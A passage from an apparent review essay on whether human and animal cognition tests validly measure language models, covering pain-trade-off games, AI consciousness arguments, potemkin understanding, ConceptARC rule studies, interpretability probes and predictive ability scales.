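Keeling, Street and colleagues at Google and the London School of Economics adapted the trade-off for language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024). They asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 in a game where the goal was to score as many points as possible. Choosing 3 gave the most points, but the prompt also said that it would bring a momentary feeling of pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10 or, in another version, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Without the threat of pain, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

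For the numerical scale, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

P(choosing 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × intensity)))

A negative β₁ means a model is less likely to choose 3 as the stated pain increases. The probability falls to one half at an intensity of −β₀/β₁, which is the model's switch point. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β₁ was −2.79, so each extra point of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by 94%. GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ also switched from mostly choosing points to mostly avoiding pain as the stated intensity rose.

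In another experiment, the models were promised a feeling of pleasure if they chose 2. Four of the nine models showed a clear trade-off in at least one version of the pain or pleasure game. Others hardly responded to intensity. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the mildest pain but almost always chose points over pleasure.

Some answers look more like reactions to words than judgements about pain. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but chose 3 again when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in less than a tenth of those with "excruciating" pain. Its explanation for one refusal was that it would not encourage self-harm, so its safety training probably influenced the result.

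Most of what connected the trade-off to pain in crabs is missing when the test is given to a language model. A model has no nociceptors and no body to injure, and choosing 3 only produces more text. An experimenter can give a crab a real shock and see what it will give up to escape, but can only describe a penalty to a model. The model's training text is also full of people weighing up pain, from medical advice to novels.

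Someone who says they would give up a point to avoid excruciating pain in an imaginary game is not in pain. Their answer shows that they know how bad excruciating pain is. They may have learned this by feeling pain, but the game doesn't test for that, and a system that has only read about pain could have learned enough to give the same answer.

Keeling and colleagues similarly conclude that some models represent how strongly different levels of pain and pleasure motivate people, but leave open whether these representations motivate the models or involve any feeling. The claim about representation is plausible, at least for models that responded smoothly to the numerical scale. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extends the game to rewards and penalties that don't use the words "pain" and "pleasure". This could show whether the behaviour depends on those words, but people also write about what they would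 give up to avoid other penalties, so models could have learned those trade-offs from text too.

One of Keeling's co-authors, the philosopher Jonathan Birch, calls a system a "sentience candidate" when there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence to design precautions. Keeling and colleagues say that the models they tested do not meet this standard, but that the results strengthen the case for treating language models as "investigation priorities". There are good reasons to investigate, but the game adds very little to them, because a model without feelings, trained on the same text, could easily have made the same choices.

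### Do tests of animal consciousness transfer?

In *Tests of Animal Consciousness are Tests of Machine Consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Leonard Dung says he thinks the best tests of animal consciousness also work for machines. One objection is that an engineer could build an unconscious machine to pass any test. Dung replies that this disqualifies only machines built for that purpose, which he calls ad hoc. If any other machine passes demanding tests, he thinks we should take the result as seriously as we would in an animal.

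It is hard to say whether a language model counts as ad hoc. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's developers did not build it to give up points when threatened with pain, but they did train it on text by people who would, which can produce the same behaviour less directly. Kristin Andrews and Birch, among others, warn that language models can "game" tests that rely on the models' written output.

Andrews and Birch also use the example of a robot rat, which helps to separate the problem of imitation from the problem of being a machine. If engineers train a robot on recordings of injured rats and it then favours a damaged leg, copying is enough to explain the behaviour. But another robot might learn only by moving around and keeping itself working, and begin to protect a damaged leg and weigh further damage against reaching its charger. This robot would be no more alive than the first, but its behaviour would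 be better evidence of feeling because nobody had supplied the pattern. It still might not be good evidence, since a controller without feelings might also learn to protect the robot's parts.

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend a more permissive rule, which is to attribute consciousness to an AI system when doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Cognitive scientists infer other things they can't observe in the same way. Many researchers instead look inside the system for the computations that a theory associates with consciousness, and conclude that it is probably not conscious if these are missing. Palminteri and Wu object that nobody agrees on which computations matter, and that large language models are too opaque for a reliable search.

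A familiar counterexample is an imaginary machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation and so behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Palminteri and Wu answer that no such machine could physically exist. This is fair, but it doesn't rule out a more realistic possibility, a system that has learned from text how people behave. That explains the behaviour in the points game at least as well as consciousness does. It also better explains why a model would avoid "extremely intense" pain but accept "excruciating" pain. So even if the principle is right, this behaviour doesn't satisfy it.

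Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, are much more pessimistic. Philosophers have long asked how anyone can know that other people are conscious when each of us has direct access only to our own mind. John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people have feelings because they have bodies like ours and behave in ways that we know, from our own case, are caused by feelings. Babic and Wilson accept that this may work for people and some animals, but argue that both parts of the analogy fail for AI.

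The same AI system can run on several sets of hardware at once, so it is unclear what its body would be, and researchers have not linked any part of that hardware to consciousness. The behavioural half of the analogy fails because similar behaviour counts as evidence of feelings only if it plausibly has a similar cause. If Mill had learned that a hidden puppeteer was moving his neighbour, the neighbour's gestures would no longer have been evidence of feelings. Babic and Wilson think that training a system to reproduce human language undermines the analogy in much the same way. Their view is close to the mimicry argument.

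They also consider inference to the best explanation, versions of the Turing test and theories of consciousness, and expect none of these to settle the question for today's AI systems or their likely successors. Keeling and colleagues are more open to evidence. They think the general design of a language model reveals little about how a large one processes information, so a large model might work more like a person than its hardware suggests.

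The two positions are more compatible than they look, because evidence can make consciousness somewhat more or less likely without establishing it. Babic and Wilson also don't claim that AI systems lack consciousness. If the analogy with humans fails, that removes a reason to think that a model feels pain without proving that it doesn't. In the points game, therefore, neither giving up a point, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, nor ignoring every threat of pain would show whether a language model feels anything.

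## How could similarity between a model and humans be established?

Psychologists can give one test to many people because they know much about what those people have in common. Researchers who want the same assurance about a language model must first decide which similarity matters, since two systems can be alike in one respect and quite different in others.

### Four kinds of similarity

A person and a computer can both add 47 and 38, but they are made of different materials and use different algorithms. The person adds 7 and 8, writes down 5 and carries 1, while the computer adds the binary numbers 101111 and 100110. People also tend to make mistakes when there is a lot to carry, which a working computer doesn't. But the skill generalises similarly far in both, as they can add pairs of numbers they have never seen together before.

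Millière and Rathkopf think this last similarity is what matters. They hold that a model is competent at addition if it adds by a general method, even one that people don't use. They call the opposite view mechanistic chauvinism. Its holders treat any real difference between a model's method and the human one as evidence that the model's method is not general, even when the model does as well as people or better.

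People are the only undisputed example of a mind that thinks with language, and language models learned from what people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf argue that human cognition is a sensible place to start, but not a condition that every mind has to meet. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of an "investigative kind", a category that guides what researchers look for first and that they can revise as they learn more. They also warn against building human biology into the definition of a capacity. If "memory" meant something only neurons can do, a model would lack memory by definition, whatever experiments showed.

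This is convincing for addition, but addition is unusually easy because anyone can check the answer to a new sum. A teacher who has watched a pupil carry correctly on ten sums can be fairly confident about the next one, because she knows the method and where it tends to go wrong. If the pupil used a method she had never seen, she would have to test long numbers, zeros and decimals separately. So a model can be competent without a human-like algorithm, but having one is a reason to expect it to succeed beyond the cases tested.

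The kind of similarity researchers must establish between a model and people depends on what they claim. To claim that a model answers a certain kind of question correctly, they need only test it on a fair sample of those questions, without showing any similarity to people. To claim that its success will carry over to related tasks, they need evidence that the model generalises as people do, at least across those tasks. The capacity claim about the Sally story is partly about how the model reaches its answer, by keeping Sally's belief separate from the facts and using that belief to answer. To support it, researchers must show that the model's algorithm is similar to people's, but only in outline.

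A model that stands in for human participants also needs to make the mistakes humans make. Being made of similar physical material to humans probably matters only for claims about experience, such as pain, and philosophers dispute whether it matters even for those.

### Why a few questions can be enough for a person

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that so few questions can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one good question can expose the mistake.

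They make the argument precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant example or definition as right (1) or wrong (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which the following holds:

For every f in F_h: if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

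Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: as 5-7-5, as 5-8-5, or as any poem of three short lines. You could then test whether someone understands the word by asking if a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, because only a person with the correct interpretation, 5-7-5, would say no. But a model might accept any three short lines unless the middle one has eight syllables. It would pass the test, yet wrongly accept a poem with lines of 4, 6 and 9 syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing such a test without understanding the concept "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have impressed visitors from a distance.

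They conclude that keystone questions are valid for models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. That condition is stronger than the argument needs. Models could misunderstand haikus in ways people don't, and the test would still be valid as long as none of those misunderstandings led to the right answers to the keystone questions. But nobody has a list of the ways models misunderstand things. This is another form of the problem of the unknown false-pass rate.

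To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme.

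After giving a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example that met certain constraints, and 40% when they had to edit one. They got about 28% of the classification questions wrong. The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing, which would get 50% wrong.

Those error rates are high for a system that can recite the definition, but it is less clear that they differ from people's. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a person who answers the keystone questions correctly as able, by definition, to use the concept, and their keystone questions ask for definitions. But students often learn to define Pareto optimality before they can spot it in a table of payoffs, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree about whether a particular Reddit post commits it. The models' error rates would be more informative if they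 were compared with those of people who had also given correct definitions.

### Correct grids and unintended rules

Another way to compare people and models is to ask each of them what rule they followed. The best-known material for this is Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019. Its puzzles have the same format as the ConceptARC puzzles described earlier, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. After a 2024 competition, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of 100 puzzles at its high-effort setting. By September 2026, the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, was nearly saturated, according to *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). ARC's creators have also released ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

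The ConceptARC puzzles are simpler, and are built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 of them to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid, and the researchers judged by hand whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended. They compared the results with those of people from an earlier study:

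| | Correct grids | Intended rule, when the grid was correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% |

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell rounds the last column to about 70% for models and 90% for people. The gap is less certain than the table suggests, because the human figure leaves out the 18.8% of rules that were missing or too unclear to judge. Counting all of those as failures would lower the human figure to 74.0%, about the same as for the models. That would be too harsh, since an unclear sentence doesn't show that the person had the wrong rule.

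The individual rules are more convincing than the percentages. In one puzzle, several coloured shapes overlap in a stack and the solver has to find the bottom one. Claude looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells it fills divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around it. This rule works on the examples and on every test grid for that puzzle, so it could not have been detected from accuracy scores, but it would fail on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape was dense. In other puzzles, a model relied on the numbers that stand for colours in its text input. The designers assigned those numbers arbitrarily, so a rule based on them would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

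Marking such rules down isn't chauvinistic, because they don't generalise. But a fair comparison has to distinguish them from rules that are only unusual, and some of the rules classed as unintended are harder to judge. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid, which Beger and colleagues describe as a substitute for the idea of containment. This would be an unusual way for a person to put it, and as Gemini worded it, the rule would miss the middle of a thick object. Still, checking whether a region connects to the edge is a general way to tell whether it lies outside a closed shape.

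The comparison is also uneven because people saw coloured pictures while the models read numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts. The models also may not have used the rules they stated. Those rules matched the models' own grids in 92–98% of cases, which is encouraging, but a rule can fit an answer without having produced it. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times each, the stated rule fell into the same category on all three runs for only 54–56% of the puzzles, so a model may not use a single rule for a given puzzle.

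### Using one rule in five ways

*PotARCin* applies the idea of potemkin understanding to ARC and tests five newer models: Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model must solve each puzzle in the usual way, write the puzzle's rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow the rule, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Each task takes place in a separate conversation.

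On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the models produced the correct grid 63–89% of the time but passed all five extra tasks on only 21–58% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, they passed all five tasks on 1–8%.

Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had already passed every task. It failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given each of the five tasks once, and 20.2% of the time when given a single task five times. The difference between varied and repeated tasks is small, so much of what looks like a gap in understanding could be unreliability.

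The study also reports that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. Since a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, this figure mostly shows that the models made mistakes after finding the rule. People do this too, as when someone can explain long division but still gets a sum wrong.

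As with the haikus, a human comparison is missing. Team members checked that the new puzzles were solvable, but they did not measure how often a person who solves one can also do all five other tasks. Beger and colleagues have good evidence that a correct grid overstates how reliably a model can use a rule, but they have not shown how far it would overstate this for a person.

### Mistakes that training predicts

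Mistakes are more informative when somebody has predicted them. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this ought to make no difference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4's results on two such tasks. When counting the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. When decoding messages written in a simple cipher, it got 51% right if the message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words.

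Even the 97% is poor evidence of counting, because a system that output "30" for every list of about that length would be right whenever the answer was 30. A test with only round answers would therefore not have revealed the problem. A person who counts the letters one by one has no comparable reason to succeed at 30 and fail at 29.

GPT-4 also makes some of the same mistakes as people. The probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 1, but people's estimates of related probabilities are often inconsistent, and Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's are inconsistent in a similar pattern. Language models, like people, are also more likely to accept an argument as logically valid when they agree with its conclusion. Since a model can pick up such errors from human text, they are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. The counting errors, which don't have this ambiguity,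 are evidence against a human-like method, and McCoy and colleagues' prediction also explains where they came from.

### Matching people's answers across many experiments

CogGym, a collection of 258 experiments by Wu and colleagues, compares the whole pattern of models' answers with that of humans. Even the best models agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other. Noise in the data could have caused some of that gap, so the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people. The new participants' answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same experiments, a difference that noise can't explain.

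Among the open models, larger ones matched people more closely (r = 0.81 for text). Once the researchers accounted for size, newer models did not match people significantly better on text or images. Progress has also been much slower than on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers can train models on many maths and coding problems with checkable answers, but not on judgments such as how much blame somebody deserves. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least closely in experiments on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for videos. But results could vary greatly between experiments from the same paper, so a label like "theory of mind" does not reliably predict where a model will resemble people.

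R² also ignores some differences. If people give three characters average blame ratings of 20, 50 and 80, and a model gives them 40, 55 and 70, R² is a perfect 1, although the model's ratings are much less extreme. For this reason, Wu and colleagues also compare the full spread of answers. Even a perfect match on both measures would only show that the answers are similar. The model would be useful for predicting what people will say, but the match would not show how the model arrived at its answers.

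### From behaviour to mechanism

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels, and Ku and colleagues apply his scheme to language models. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level covers how its physical parts carry them out. For a cash register, the requirement that the total not depend on the order of the items belongs to the computational level. Whether the register works in decimal or binary belongs to the algorithmic level, and whether it contains gears or chips belongs to the implementation level.

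The levels help because evidence at one can narrow down the possibilities at another. McCoy and colleagues used the task a model is trained on, predicting the next token, to work out what mistakes to expect. Researchers can also work backwards from mistakes to the algorithms that could have produced them. Several algorithms usually remain possible, and looking inside the network then helps to narrow them down.

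One method is to train a probe, a small program that reads a particular fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe could identify where Sally thinks the marble is, including in new stories where she is mistaken, the network would contain that information. But the model might not use it to answer, and could instead be relying on cues in the wording.

To find out, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see what happens to its answers. In a version of the story where nobody moves the marble, Sally rightly believes it is in the basket. Suppose researchers could alter only the record of her belief, from "basket" to "box". A model that uses this record should now say that Sally will look in the box, but still say that the marble is in the basket. If both answers changed, the researchers would have altered something less specific than her belief. Russin and colleagues'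 work on Qwen3-32B followed this logic. Erasing familiar rankings damaged the model's answers about them but left it able to reason through new statements.

### What a network groups together

A recent study of ConceptARC puzzles shows what researchers can learn without intervening. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If the model had had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles, so it seems to have found a reliable rule for some of them.

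The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity just after it had read the examples for each puzzle. They asked whether puzzles that shared a label had more similar activity than puzzles that did not. Their measure is the probability

P(distance to a puzzle with the same label < distance to a puzzle with a different label)

which is 50% if the label makes no difference. In the early layers of the network, the grids' layout mattered most. At a later layer, the score reached 73.4% for the operation that a puzzle requires, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object. At that layer it was only 64.5% for ConceptARC's own concepts. In other words, two puzzles about moving things tended to look alike to the network even if one was about "inside and outside" and the other about "above and below".

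The grouping probably reflects more than a visual resemblance between puzzles with the same operation, or at least more than the visual features Mondorf and colleagues measured. When they restricted the comparison to visually similar puzzles, the score for operations fell only slightly, to 71.6%, while the visual features alone gave about 60%.

The researchers call the result correlational because they did not change the model's activity to see whether its answers changed. Grouping the puzzles by operation internally doesn't guarantee that a network can solve them. VARC, a far smaller network that the researchers trained only on these puzzles, grouped them even more strongly, at 86.2%, but got only 18% of the grids right. The two grouping percentages are not strictly comparable, because they come from different kinds of representation.

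### What this adds to a test score, and how it can mislead

In the earlier worked example, passing a test with a false-pass rate of 60% raised the probability that the model had the capacity from 0.50 to 0.60. Suppose a probe also finds the relevant information inside the model. If probes would find it in 90% of systems with the capacity and 60% of those without it, whatever the test result, the probability rises to 0.69. A successful intervention should be much rarer in systems that lack the capacity. If interventions would succeed in 80% of systems with the capacity and only 10% of those without it, a success alone raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.92. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether a system uses the information that researchers find in it.

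Internal evidence can also help to distinguish a general method unlike a human's from a narrow shortcut, which scores alone often can't do. But researchers risk finding what they went looking for. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers can decode a feature or a circuit from a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does. A researcher who finds a pattern that varies with Sally's belief will naturally call it "Sally's belief", which suggests that it does everything a belief does in a person, even though it may only track the last place mentioned in a sentence about Sally.

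Mondorf and colleagues partly avoided this by testing several sets of labels against each other, and the concepts that people had built the puzzles around were not the best fit. But they chose every set themselves, and the network may group puzzles by something they didn't think to measure. The result also doesn't show that the network differs from people, who might group the puzzles mainly by operation too if asked to sort them.

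### Does either route escape the circularity problem?

The behavioural route avoids this problem most clearly when the evidence goes against similarity. GPT-4's trouble with 29 is unlike human counting, whether or not a counting test is valid for GPT-4. Evidence for similarity is harder to obtain, because training on human text may have produced the match, and any further task used as a check may also allow shortcuts. Researchers can still make progress by choosing tasks on which the rival explanations predict different results. For example, Claude's density rule and the intended rule give the same answers on the original puzzle, but they would give different answers for a stack with a dense shape at the bottom.

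Internal evidence doesn't come from the test score, so it avoids the simplest form of circular reasoning. But it still depends on behaviour, because researchers interpret a pattern of activity by seeing when it appears and how altering it changes the model's answers. They can still detect a wrong interpretation, because it will eventually predict an answer that the model doesn't give. Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to keep revising their ideas about capacities and mechanisms in light of each other, and think this may produce categories made for language models instead of people.

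To show that a model uses the same algorithm as people, researchers also need to know which algorithm people use, and that is harder to find out. They can't erase a single belief from a child's brain to see where the child then looks for the marble. Most of what psychologists know about how people pass such tests comes from the tests themselves, along with people's mistakes and reaction times. For now, researchers can compare the two algorithms only in outline, for instance by checking whether a model, like a person, represents what Sally believes separately from what is true.

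## Should human tests be dropped, adapted or kept?

Evaluators have to decide what to do with existing tests before they can tell whether a model works like a person. Some researchers would stop treating human tests as measurements of AI systems, others would adapt them with methods from animal and child psychology, and others would keep them for modest purposes. They disagree partly about which conclusions evaluators should try to reach.

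### Building tests for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that a model's score on a human test need not measure the human trait, just as a reading of 0 from a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm would not mean that the robot had died. Their main reason is the lack of measurement invariance between people and models. They also object that many studies could hardly have produced evidence against the claim they set out to test. For example, a researcher who compares a model's personality scores with the human average can say that the model looks human-like if the scores match and that it has a different personality if they don't.

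Agreement between benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark, "IntelliBench", whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. But if those benchmarks measure something else, such as how much computation went into training a model, the correlation suggests that IntelliBench measures that too.

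They also worry that news of a model passing the bar exam may encourage the public to trust it as they would trust a lawyer. Misplaced trust can do harm. A federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up, though this doesn't show that exam results were the reason they trusted it.

Sühr and colleagues propose identifying how models differ from one another and building tests for those differences. Anxiety might be meaningless for models, and some useful constructs might have no human counterpart. Researchers would have some advantages over psychologists who test people. They can ask a model the same question again with the answer options reordered, and the first attempt won't affect the second. They can also give every model the same extra training on a type of task before testing it, so that differences in preparation matter less.

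The proposal leaves open how to define and sample the target population that calibration requires. Researchers have not agreed whether it should consist of models, personas or repeated runs. A representative sample of models would be hard to draw because so many are variants of a few originals. Specialised models, such as those for writing code, may also need separate treatment.

Models also change so quickly that a test calibrated on one generation may not suit the next, and once its items are public, developers may train on them. Sühr and colleagues suggest that researchers may need ways of measuring that don't depend on a fixed population. Nobody knows which constructs to measure, either. A statistical analysis may find a dimension along which models differ, but as with IntelliBench, researchers would still have to show that it reflects more than the amount of computation used in training.

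Until researchers solve these problems, evaluators can use the proposal mainly to identify conclusions they should not draw. It is also milder than its title, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of human traits without further evidence.

### Borrowing the methods of psychology

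In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz agree that human tests often suit models badly, but recommend adapting the methods that animal psychologists developed for the same problem. They start from the "cognition thesis", the idea that systems with very different structures can have cognition if their parts are arranged in the right way. On this view, experiments are needed to find out whether a particular AI system has a particular capacity.

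One of their examples is neural networks that recognise objects in pictures, sometimes more accurately than people. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make the networks' accuracy collapse, because the networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. Testing them only on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this.

Using control conditions avoids some of the problems with building tests for AI, because they don't require a representative sample. A researcher can study a single model, just as Pfungst studied a single horse, Clever Hans. The conclusion then applies only to that model and to the shortcuts the researcher tested for.

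Mitchell's six principles, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, come from the same tradition. Suppose a model gets 88% of the items on a test right. Each principle leads to a question that this figure doesn't answer:

| Principle | What an evaluator would still need to ask |
|---|---|
| Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things | Would the result seem as impressive if the model did not write such fluent English? |
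| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls | Could a shortcut have produced the correct answers? |
| Create new variations of the items | Does accuracy hold up after changes that would not trouble a person? |
| Be curious about mechanisms | How did the model reach its correct answers? |
| Distinguish performance from competence | Did some of the failures have nothing to do with the capacity? |
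| Analyse failures and welcome negative results | What do the 12% of items that the model got wrong have in common? |

The fourth question mattered in the ConceptARC study, where a model sometimes produced a correct grid without finding the intended rule. To illustrate the second principle, Mitchell describes a dispute about human infants. In a 2007 study, infants as young as six months watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one scene, and a square pushed it down in another. When offered both shapes, nearly all the infants reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help.

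In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the shape in that scene instead. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the infants chose each shape about half the time. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have made it harder to see that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

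The original researchers ran controls, including one for a preference for upward movement, but still missed a plausible alternative explanation. A capacity claim may therefore survive one set of controls and fail the next. The large replication came 17 years after the first study, and a language model would be long out of date by then. The experiments would still be useful, because researchers could rerun them on newer models, provided the items had not leaked into the training data.

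### Keeping benchmarks as rankings

Other researchers defend existing tests as a way to rank models rather than to measure a trait. Moritz Hardt takes this view, according to Sühr and colleagues, and thinks that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning by letting researchers try any method that improves the score. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known collections of labelled photographs in 2019, many models' accuracy changed considerably, but their ranking stayed much the same. A benchmark can therefore identify the better of two models without reliably estimating how good either one is.

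Later work found that rankings are stable only if the models learned from the same data. This seriously limits rankings of language models, because developers train them on different data and often keep that data secret. One model may outrank another only because its developer prepared it for that kind of test. Sühr and colleagues suggest giving both models the same extra training on the task, which would make the comparison fairer. The ranking would then compare the models after that training rather than as released.

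Rankings that compare people with models are even less likely to carry over to other tasks, because people and models learn from quite different experience. For example, a model that scores higher than most law students on an exam may not be better than them at interviewing a client.

The wording and layout of a prompt can also reverse a ranking of models. De Langis and colleagues gave each of their five tasks in 30 versions, combining three paraphrases of the instructions with ten ways of laying out the items. When one of two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, led by at least ten percentage points in one version, the other led by at least ten points in another version 16% of the time. A ranking based on a single version may therefore only show which model does better with that prompt.

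### Scales that predict success

An evaluator may also want to know how a model will do on a task nobody has tried. A ranking can't predict this. An average score helps only a little, because a model that gets 80% on a mathematics benchmark probably has a better than 80% chance on the easy questions and a worse chance on the hard ones.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built 18 scales for this purpose, in a project called ADeLe. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and examples for every level. GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings closely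 matched the ones five people had agreed on.

The researchers then tested 15 language models and fitted a curve for each model on each scale. A standard form for such a curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (d − a)))

Here d is the level a question demands, and k sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. The model's ability, a, is the level at which it succeeds half the time, provided that no other demand of the question is greater. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1, it would succeed on 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

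Unlike average accuracy, ability defined this way doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama got 62% of the relevant science questions right. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would bring its average below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding or removing other models doesn't change the result either, because the calculation uses only one model's results. This is one way to address the problem of defining a population, though the researchers have to choose the scales in advance instead of deriving them from how models differ.

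Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict which questions that model would answer correctly. Each program was trained on the model's past successes and failures, using the ratings and a measure of how easy each question is to guess. They scored the predictions with AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Predicting from a model's average accuracy scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance.

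The program scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entire unseen benchmarks. Another program, based on a language model, did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones. The first program's predicted probabilities were off by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in April 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would have been 71% accurate, which makes the 88% less impressive. The 88% may also be an AUROC rather than an accuracy, since the 2025 version of the study reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o.

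The results are still good evidence that the scales track something that makes questions hard for models. The evidence is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, which are now the most widely used. Predictions on new benchmarks got worse mainly for these models, partly because the collection had few questions hard enough to make them fail.

Good predictions also don't show that the names of the scales describe what happens inside a model. The Sally story might count as level 4 on the "mind modelling" scale because solving it seems to require that level. But a model that answers from memory gets the same credit as one that tracks Sally's belief. The scale for unusual questions should reduce this problem for well-known stories, but the mind-modelling results rest on only about 300 questions. A high mind-modelling score is therefore best read as a forecast of how the model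 will do on similar questions.

### Looking for human-like behaviour

Human tests can also reveal behaviour that needs explaining. This behaviour is worth studying even if language models are trained only to predict the next token, because a simple training goal can produce a complicated system. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that calling models "just next-token predictors" is like calling people "just next-child producers" because evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants. People also had reasons for writing the training text, so a model might predict it better by representing those reasons.

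Hussain and colleagues also reject the stance that a language model is "just a machine". Defining cognition as human would rule out chimpanzees as well as machines. They ask critics to name the capacity that models supposedly lack and to apply the same standards to models and people. They add that anyone who attributes a model's success to memory should provide evidence, and that people use memory in reasoning tests too.

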